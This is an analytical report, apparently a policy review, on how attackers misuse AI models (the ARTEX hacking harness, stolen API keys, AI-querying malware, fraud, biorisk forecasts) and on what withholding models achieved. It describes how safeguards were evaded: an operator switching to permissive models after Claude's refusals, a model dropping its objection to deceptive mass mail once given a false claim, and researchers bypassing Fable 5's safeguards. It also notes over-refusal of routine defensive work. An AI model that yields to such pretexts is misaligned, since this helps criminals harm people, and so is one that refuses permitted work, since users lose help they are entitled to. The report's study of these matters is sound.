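Autumn-27 took the original code offline on 8 October, saying that he had built it only for authorised tests and had no part in the attacks. By then other people had copies, and they have continued to develop their own versions. Somebody also sells a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. CrowdStrike first saw Vapor Panda use ARTEX nine days after Autumn-27 took the code offline.

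In early November, the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About 650 had identical set-ups in two blocks of addresses, leaving roughly 815 that look like separate deployments. Check Point counted 1,608 live panels. Legitimate testers also use ARTEX, so neither figure measures the number of criminals, and both must miss many panels hidden behind firewalls.

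ARTEX is a harness, not a model, but its author ran into the same problem as a developer who tries to recall open weights. Restricting ARTEX before publication might have helped for a while, but the long-term benefit would probably have been small because attackers also use similar free tools, such as HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the computers that ran ARTEX.

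### Hosted service or downloaded weights

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access to the models as a hosted service, so a report that an attack ran "on DeepSeek" could mean either. Withholding the weights would directly affect only attackers who run the models themselves or buy access from someone other than DeepSeek who does.

No public account appears to settle whether Vapor Panda used a hosted model. CrowdStrike expects Chinese groups to keep pairing tools like ARTEX with "commercially available" models, which suggests hosted services but doesn't show what this campaign used. The evidence from other campaigns is clearer. The hacker whose files Unit 42 read had connected his agent directly to DeepSeek's own service. In the largest campaign Amazon found, agents stole API keys, the passwords that let a program use a hosted model at the account holder's expense, and used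 them to pay for further thefts.

Check Point's cost estimate for the certificate thefts uses DeepSeek's published prices, so it assumes the agents ran on a hosted service and isn't evidence that they did. The volume of work does suggest a hosted service. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens in 15 days, or nearly 28,000 a second, which is far too much for a home computer. A few rented servers might manage it, but at Check Point's estimated prices, each billion tokens cost $19 to $42, so an attacker had little reason to set them up.

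So attackers used hosted models in every case where the evidence is clear. Withholding DeepSeek's weights would not by itself have stopped them, because DeepSeek served them its models, either willingly or without noticing the misuse. Better monitoring by DeepSeek might have stopped them. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests from an account that OpenAI linked to the hacker in Unit 42's report, and OpenAI disabled the account before Unit 42 contacted it.

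Published weights still make such a ban less effective. If DeepSeek closed an attacker's account, he could use the same model through another company that hosts it. If every company refused him, he could rent servers and run the model himself, which nobody can prevent once the weights are out. The weights therefore matter as a fallback even where no attacker has been seen using them.

These cases also provide rare evidence of attackers substituting one model for another. When Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked some of an ARTEX operator's commands, he switched to more permissive Chinese models, as ARTEX is built to allow. TeamT5 said that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards troublesome, while DeepSeek is cheap, good enough and permissive. It had recorded no cases involving the more capable Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive to run.

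These attackers cared more about a model's price and permissiveness than about having the best one available. That weakens the case for withholding a new leading model to prevent routine intrusions. Claude's refusals may still have been useful, because the agent the attackers switched to treated the word "success" as evidence of money without checking the wallet, and a stronger model might have made fewer such mistakes. Nobody has measured how much the switch hindered the attackers.

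### Stolen accounts

Attackers can also use a restricted model through somebody else's account. An operation called Zerofot collected nearly 3,000 working API keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks. ETN describes a criminal market that resells access to commercial models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the operators of another scanner, Bissa, searched specifically for keys to AI services. It adds that thieves probably want the keys so that the rightful owner is blamed for any later abuse.

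A trusted access scheme that gives a powerful model to thousands of vetted defenders also creates thousands of accounts worth stealing. The host can reduce this risk by tying each account to particular devices and watching for sudden changes in use. It can also cancel a stolen key, which is a large advantage because it cannot revoke copied weights.

### Malware and self-spreading packages

Some malware now queries a language model while it runs. Mandiant describes two examples, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which do this to avoid detection. A third program, QUIETVAULT, used an AI tool already on the victim's computer to help find and steal software developers' passwords. A company that hosts a model can cut off malware that relies on it, but the company would have more trouble noticing QUIETVAULT, because its requests would appear to come from an ordinary customer.

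Check Point calls JADEPUFFER the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end after a person started it. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no such case.

No worm that installs its own model, like the one Guan and colleagues built in a laboratory, seems to have appeared outside a laboratory. The worms that have spread through software packages are conventional. In September 2025, Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code, by stealing developers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their packages. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written one of the worm's scripts, based on the script's comments and emoji.

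That evidence is weak, because a person can write in the same style or copy a script that a model wrote for somebody else, and a careful criminal would delete the comments. Even if the judgment is right, it doesn't identify the model, and many free models can write a short script, so restricting the leading models would probably have made no difference to Shai-Hulud. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) links to an account of a later npm worm that poisoned AI programming tools.

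### Fraud

The reported fraud cases mostly involve routine work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted scam networks that appeared to operate from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. The estimate covers only uses that OpenAI can recognise, and one successful scam may do more harm than three warnings prevent.

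Closing such accounts delays a scam network somewhat and may produce records for the police. The network would probably still have a model to use, since the German phishing trial used small models that anyone can run on a gaming computer.

Talos found a mass-mailing operation with tens of millions of email addresses. Its owner relied on AI for nearly all the programming. The model at first objected that the messages were misleading, but dropped the objection when he said the recipients were his own former users, although the project's files contradicted him. The resulting system never signed its messages properly, so Gmail began to limit them, and much of the model's work was repairing faults it had introduced.

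More skilled criminals seem to benefit more from AI. BREEZE COMET, a group that makes fraudulent transfers through Brazilian banking software, put four different backdoors into the same networks, so removing one did not lock the group out. Expert Insights' *BREEZE COMET Built Four Backdoors To Survive Partial Eviction* (2026) reports that Mandiant connects the group's tools with generative AI. Writing four such programs in different languages would normally take a lot of work, and models excel at this kind of job. The work also looks legitimate when divided into small pieces, so it would be hard to make models refuse the right requests.

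Restricting language models would do little to prevent some AI fraud. Amazon describes one campaign that used a live deepfake, a false face on video, to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The face came from a different kind of AI, which has to be controlled separately.

### The sceptics' reading

Many investigators think that AI has made familiar attacks more efficient without producing new ones. Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", because most still came from human mistakes and badly maintained systems. It said much the same about ARTEX, whose users still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software, according to iTnews. ARTEX also leaves obvious traces, putting its own name in file and account names and filling the victim's logs with failed attempts.

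Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reached a similar view after studying attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, waited two weeks and then installed a program that took orders from an AI system. It gained control of administrators' accounts within four days. Kaspersky wrote that the attacks were new in their speed and ease, and that defenders could detect each step in the usual ways.

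Unit 42's case is the most favourable to the sceptics. The hacker's agent chose its own targets and looked for published flaws, then tried two attacks. Both failed because the targets were not set up in the vulnerable way. The same man, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent's main effect was to expose him. However, Unit 42 thought the agent had come close, and that targets with weaker settings would have been compromised.

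Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher, said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, and compared the ARTEX campaigns in Google's report to low-skilled attackers "firing into the sky to see what would happen". Check Point's records show agents working for days without further instructions. The accounts are compatible because a person still chose the goal in every campaign, but both depend heavily on what "autonomous" means.

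The sceptics are probably right about technique, but efficiency alone can do enough harm. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a hacker working by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while an ARTEX controller could exceed 1,500. Most of those commands may achieve nothing, but if Vapor Panda got into only the nine organisations that CrowdStrike confirmed, it still averaged almost one a day. CrowdStrike also argued, according to the National Law Review (2026), that the agents' broad skills probably let one operator try more kinds of attack than he could by hand.

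It is harder to say how much of this activity AI caused. No report gives the number of intrusions Vapor Panda would have managed in the same 11 days without AI. TeamT5 says that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI, but the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of that rise could have come from investigators learning what to look for.

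Reports also disagree about who benefits. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks. Talos found that beginners could make crude but working tools and could not improve them, while skilled users built far more effective ones. If Talos is right, vetting that mainly excludes amateurs would leave the more dangerous users with other ways to get access.

### Terrorism, chemistry and biology

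No publicly documented chemical or biological attack appears to have depended on help from a language model. Chemical and biological attacks were rare before chatbots existed, so a few years without an AI-assisted one are weak evidence that the risk is low.

Terrorists and other violent people have used chatbots, as they use search engines. In January 2025 the police in Las Vegas said that a man who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only information already public on the internet. His case would belong in a count of attackers who consulted a chatbot, but probably not in a count of attacks that a chatbot made possible, so such totals are hard to interpret without knowing the criteria used.

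The most serious biological cases are five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involved working scientists. None proves that anyone intended to make a weapon, and scientists who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons may ask many of the same questions. When Claude rejected requests, users took some of them to more permissive models.

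It is unclear what Claude added, because Anthropic can read a conversation but can't observe the laboratory work. It can't know whether an answer worked or whether the scientist already knew it. The five cases also don't give a rate of misuse, because they are only the ones that a single company noticed and chose to publish. Nobody has comparable information about people who run models privately.

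These scientists might well have passed a credential check, and they could take refused requests elsewhere. Monitoring did at least reveal the cases and let Anthropic ban accounts that misused Claude, but only because the users had come to a hosted model first.

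## Forecasts and numerical risk estimates

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but this method can't give a precise estimate for deliberate pandemics because nobody is known to have started one. A count of zero is compatible with very different risks. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of no deliberate pandemic in ten years would be 97%. If it were 1.5% a year, the chance would still be 86%. Ruling out even the lower figure with 95% confidence would take about a thousand years without a deliberate pandemic.

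Most of the historical record predates capable AI models. This is one reason *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of AI risk have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numerical probabilities, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for power plants. Another approach is a scenario model, which breaks an attack into stages, assigns a number to each and multiplies them, though someone usually still has to guess several of the numbers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that experts with similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

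### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The best-known survey of forecasts on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. They questioned 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Workshop attendees may worry more than other biologists do, but the generalists gave similar answers.

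Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI models could do, and under some of those scenarios with safeguards added.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
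| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The order of the second and third rows is strange, because the median expert gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza virus than to one in which a model does well on a written test, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. The figures are probably too rough to rank capabilities, but they show that experts expected capable models to make the risk several times higher.

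These estimates are also conditional forecasts, so they don't isolate the effect of the capability being tested. An expert told to assume that a model matches top virologists may reasonably infer that AI has advanced in other ways too, and raise the estimate for that reason.

Most participants expected models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The institute thought models had probably also reached its level for long written answers about creating biological threats.

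### Closed weights as part of a package

The 0.4% in the last row applies to two safeguards together. The first was a requirement that leading models keep their weights private and have protection against jailbreaks. The second was a legal requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The study gives no separate figure for keeping weights private.

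The value of restriction in this scenario depends on how much DNA screening would achieve without it. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure removes the same fraction of the added risk. Either one alone would then lower the total risk from 1.25% to about 0.6%, and adding the other would lower it to 0.4%. Restriction would lower the risk by about 0.65 percentage points without screening, but by only about 0.2 points if screening were already in place.

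The experts were also judging a rule for all leading models, which is very different from one developer's decision to withhold its own. The rule would achieve less today because open-weight models now also outscore experts on the virology test.

### How forecasters reacted to the laboratory trial

Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast implied that o3's result would raise the risk to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the institute of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, conducted after o3's result was public. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, which gives no sign that they applied the earlier conditional forecast. The respondents were different, and the question now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but that change should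 have raised the estimate if anything. The forecasters may have decided that the virology test meant less than the first panel had assumed.

The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so only part of the median estimate concerns deliberate misuse of a model.

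Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results of the eight-week laboratory trial, in which models gave novices less help than most had expected. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. Virologists had made the least accurate predictions about the trial. They expected 40% of the people with models to finish the core tasks, compared with the superforecasters' median of 16% and the actual result of 5%. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence about who forecasts best, but it is a reason not to assume that virologists are good at predicting what novices can do.

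Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would change their estimates. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would only about double the risk. This makes sense if novices are only one source of danger and laboratory work is only one of the obstacles they face.

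### A model of lone attackers

Righetti's scenario model covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies the number of people with the means to try by the share who could make a virus, the share who would overcome practical obstacles such as detection, the share who would want to cause such an epidemic in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would follow.

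He does this separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. In his AI scenario, he assumes that models enable another 10% of people with such a bachelor's degree to make influenza virus, and also help them plan an attack. The table shows the calculation for these graduates using his central figures.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
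|---|---|---|
| Graduates with enough money | 20 million | 20 million |
| Could make the virus | 1% | 11% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| **Chance of an epidemic per year** | **0.04%** | **0.9%** |

(A summary table in the report labels the 33% as the share who would be caught or stopped, but Righetti defines this factor as the share who succeed.)

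The figure in the last row rises 22-fold. Better laboratory skill multiplies it by 11, and the assumption that twice as many graduates would try doubles it again. That assumption is plausible, since people may attempt what they think they can do, but tests of a model cannot measure how many would try.

For all three groups together, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. (Multiplying his central figures gives slightly higher chances than his simulations do.) His 90% range is 0.15% to 13% for the 1.0% chance, and about 1,200 to 305,000 for the 14,000 deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures, with a median of 8,000 deaths and a similarly wide range.

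This model and the institute's survey share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. Righetti helped write the survey, used its answers to set some of the model's factors, and had the institute's help in running his review.

Righetti's central AI scenario also assumes a large effect. In it, AI raises the share of novices who can make influenza virus by ten percentage points. That is about the largest effect consistent with the laboratory trial's results, and the trial used easier, separate tasks. Newer models may have reached that level, but nobody has shown it. Righetti points out that most would-be attackers give up within months, so a model that helps only the very patient would add little. But his estimates leave out states and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so they do not cover all the risk from biological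 misuse.

### From hacking tests to expected losses

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, which gives modellers a better starting point. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

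Some forecasters estimate an attack's chance of success by listing the steps it requires and assuming that the attacker must complete every one. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. For example, an attack with eight steps and an 80% chance of success at each succeeds 17% of the time. If a model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 43% of the time.

The link from a model's test score to these factors is mostly a matter of judgment.

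| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Skill of the AI model | Measured, on 40 hacking puzzles (Cybench) or 40 real software flaws (BountyBench) |
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Estimated from incident data and case studies, then reviewed by an expert |
| Effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms | Judged by nine experts |
| Effect of AI on the other eight kinds of attack | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five imaginary experts, with one human checking for implausible answers |

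Experts read descriptions of increasingly difficult test tasks and estimated how much a model that could solve each task would change each factor. After discussing their reasons, they answered again. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that level. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate experts for the other scenarios because the full set needed thousands of estimates. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 15% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower. In the full model, the humans' estimate of the increase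 in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The average of the humans' results also lay above the middle half of their range, because a few very large possible losses accounted for much of the expected loss.

The best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Whether it helped amateurs or experts more varied across the risk models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They also acknowledge that neither test measures social engineering, so the phishing estimates are based partly on how well AI models solve hacking problems.

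These models compare attackers who have almost no useful AI with attackers who have unrestricted access to it, so they estimate total risk, not the marginal risk of releasing one more AI model. But unlike the biological estimates, they make predictions that people could check against incidents each year.

### A high estimate without a call for restriction

Some people accept a high estimate of the danger and still do not oppose open weights. In 2025 a writer on an online forum estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year, in expectation, than hosting similar models behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths came from an increase of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed around 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1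 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest must come from a larger increase or from deadlier pandemics.

He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights outweighed those deaths. The danger that people might lose control of much more powerful AI changed his conclusion. Published weights help researchers outside the large companies study that problem, and they make the public more aware of it. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, so publication would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced the danger by one part in 16,000.

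Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the writer noted that open weights might instead increase the danger by helping more people advance AI. If they increased it by one part in 16,000, the expected harm would double. He thought release was probably beneficial on balance, but too uncertain to justify campaigning for it, and he also advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against it. He expected publication to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without help, or help invent new biological weapons.

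One commenter objected that safety researchers mostly worked with small open-weight models and hardly used the largest ones. If so, developers could publish small models, with virology removed from their training data, and keep most of the benefit. The writer replied that researchers did use somewhat larger models and would probably use more of them, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain. The commenter's objection is strong because the case for tolerating so many deaths depends on research that requires large open-weight models. The writer had also said that the benefit would be much lower if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

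Others questioned the number of deaths. One pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. The writer agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his estimate, especially if early attacks inspired others. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low. A third estimated from records since 1900 that epidemics kill an average of 2.4 million people a year, scaled to today's population, so the added deaths would raise that average by about 4%.

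### The estimates on one scale

The biological estimates can be compared if each is converted to an added probability per year. The table omits the cyber models because their results are in dollars and their developers advise against relying on the exact amounts.

| Estimate | Comparison | Added chance per year | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches top virologists, against no condition | 1.2 points | At least 1,200 |
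| Parry and colleagues | Novices do five times better with models, against the original forecast | 0.4 points | Not given |
| Righetti | AI helps lone attackers, against no such help | 0.85 points | 12,000 |
| Forum post | Open weights, against hosted models with good safeguards | A little over 0.1 points | 100,000 |

(The first figure for deaths uses the smallest epidemic that would count, so the real expectation is higher.)

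The forum post gives the lowest added chance but the highest death toll. It considers pandemics that kill at least 30 million people, while Righetti's central figure is 2.5 million deaths. The post is the only estimate that compares publishing weights with hosting a model safely. The other three concern what AI can do, whoever controls it, so they set a rough upper limit on what restriction could prevent in their scenarios.

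### Changing one input tenfold

Righetti considers the evidence weak on what share of people would want to start an epidemic, and says experts disagree about it. He multiplies his factors, so an error in that share changes his result proportionally. The table shows the results with the share ten times lower and ten times higher for every group, and the other factors unchanged. It then adds an invented example in which withholding a model denies it to a quarter of these attackers for a year.

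| Share of people who would try | Annual risk without and with AI | Added deaths per year | Deaths that withholding prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Righetti's figure | 0.015% and 0.1% | 1,200 | 300 |
| Righetti's figure | 0.15% and 1.0% | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Ten times his figure | 1.5% and about 10% | 120,000 | 30,000 |

If restriction also caused 300 deaths, as in the earlier pathogen example, withholding the model would prevent as many deaths as it caused in the first row and a hundred times as many in the last. History does not rule out the last row either, because at a risk of 1.5% a year, there would be a 69% chance of going 25 years without an epidemic of this kind.

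This range depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic, so better tests of models would not narrow it. Righetti suggests that national security agencies may hold private data on that number.

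## Release decisions as evidence: models withheld, staged and given away

Forecasters have to guess what attackers would do with access to a model. Past releases offer a partial check on these guesses, because some developers have withheld models, some have released them in stages, and others have published similar ones for anyone to download.

### A weak natural experiment

Release decisions make a poor natural experiment. In a natural experiment, events happen to divide people into groups much as a researcher would have, so comparing the groups shows the effect of whatever separates them. But once a model is public, it is available everywhere, so no control group goes without it. Developers also tend to withhold the models they consider most dangerous, so withheld and released models differ in more than availability.

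Harm can also go undetected. Suppose publishing a model leads to 50 extra break-ins a year, and investigators identify the attacker's model in one break-in out of 20. They would link only two or three of the 50 to the model, and still couldn't say whether those attackers would have succeeded with another one. If a developer withholds a model and no harm follows, that alone doesn't show whether the restriction worked or the model was never dangerous.

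Release decisions are better evidence of how long a restriction lasts, what defenders do with the time, and who bears the cost.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing messages. It published larger versions in stages and the full model's weights in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published a copy of similar size in August, six months after the announcement, having trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

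Nobody identified a flood of fake news from GPT-2, before or after its full release in November 2019. But the model often struggled to stay coherent for a full page, so there may not have been much harm for the staged release to prevent.

Meta tried another kind of limit in February 2023 with LLaMA, sending the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them online. Two US senators later warned Meta that the leak could lead to spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Programmers soon had the smaller versions running on laptops, and Stanford researchers fine-tuned one to follow instructions for less than $600. Investigators do not appear to have traced any major attack to the leaked weights, though an attacker who ran them privately would have left little evidence of using them. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

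Meta's restriction on LLaMA failed because Meta gave out the model files, and one recipient was enough to leak them. The trusted access schemes of 2026 avoid this by giving vetted users a hosted service instead of the files.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

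About 50 organisations got access at first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The roughly 150 organisations invited in June were in more than 15 countries, and many ran power, water, health or communications services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on that one organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

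In the first month, according to Anthropic, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's result is the most informative because it counts repairs and compares two models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, as PC Gamer's *Defenders finally have a chance to win decisively* also reported. That was over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 for version 148, though its programmers may also have searched harder the second time.

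Anthropic also searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, for vulnerabilities, and it publishes a running tally of the results. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and most of the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
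| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| **Share of reported flaws patched** | **6%** | **12%** |

Most of the possible flaws in the top row are unconfirmed. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 that the model had rated serious and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer repairs, 217, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) repeats that number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are flaws that Anthropic's public list marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they answered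 the report. He adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

Even on the higher count, seven of every eight reported flaws still had no known patch seven months after the programme began. Anthropic attributes the delay to the time people need to check, report and repair flaws, and says some maintainers asked it to slow down. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Cornelißen reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found only one minor flaw among them.

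Defenders may therefore need other things more than a stronger model. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches in the table, although these customers were repairing their own code and did not have to persuade a volunteer to patch it.

### How dangerous Mythos Preview was

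In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they cannot check. Anthropic concedes that many models on general sale can find large numbers of flaws, and claims Mythos is better only at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting those it finds. Outside tests such as AISI's 32-step attack support the claim about exploitation.

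VulnCheck argues that the danger was exaggerated because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports about 200 exploited flaws out of 95,000 catalogued this year, or 0.2%. The two figures use different lists of exploited flaws, and two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no sign that attackers found these flaws less useful than most. Anthropic also tried to prevent exploitation by withholding the model and warning maintainers, so the number would be low if the plan had worked.

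### OpenAI's withheld cyber functions

OpenAI withheld some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI then put the model on general sale with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities. Ordinary customers lose much less this way than they would if the model were withheld, but the approach works only as well as the safeguards do. There appears to be no public count of the flaws those testers have helped to fix.

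OpenAI has published results for another unreleased model, which it built for security work and used to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In October, according to Hackaday, the model produced 948 working exploits that would give someone with an ordinary account on a computer full control of it. The search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit, whereas a well-known hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one. OpenAI says it is reporting the flaws to the kernel's developers and submitting patches. A criminal with the same model could have produced these exploits at the same price, so the case for restricting it is fairly strong.

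During the ten days of OpenAI's search, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of this kind and were publicly discussing about 300 more.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic reported another serious Linux flaw, for which Claude had written a working exploit, and the kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October. By 31 October, two major suppliers of Linux systems, Ubuntu and Red Hat, had still not passed the fix on to their users. By early November, the researcher Marcus Hutchins had seen internet scans that looked like a search for vulnerable machines. Withholding the model could not help users who were still waiting for the fix, because attackers could use the published fix to find the flaw.

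### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected Glasswing partners. A week earlier the company had written that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release of such a model.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department, in a private letter, required Anthropic to get the government's permission before any foreign national used either model, wherever that person lived (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

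The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), three less capable models found the same flaws, and all the models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts, not cutting-edge".

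If so, leaving Fable 5 on sale added almost no risk from this technique. But CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that users would soon unlock the model's more dangerous abilities. A small gap in the safeguards can be a sign of a larger one, and the provider can switch off a hosted model while people investigate. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a broad bypass that unlocked those abilities.

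The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it (rounded down to two weeks in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, so some of the harm to users has continued after the suspension. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work.

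Fable 5, a leading model, became unavailable after three days on sale and returned 19 days later. This is about as close to a controlled test as a release decision gets, but a fall in attacks during the gap would have been hard to detect or interpret. The model had been on sale only briefly, and its safeguards already blocked most of what an attacker would have wanted.

### How long a restriction lasts

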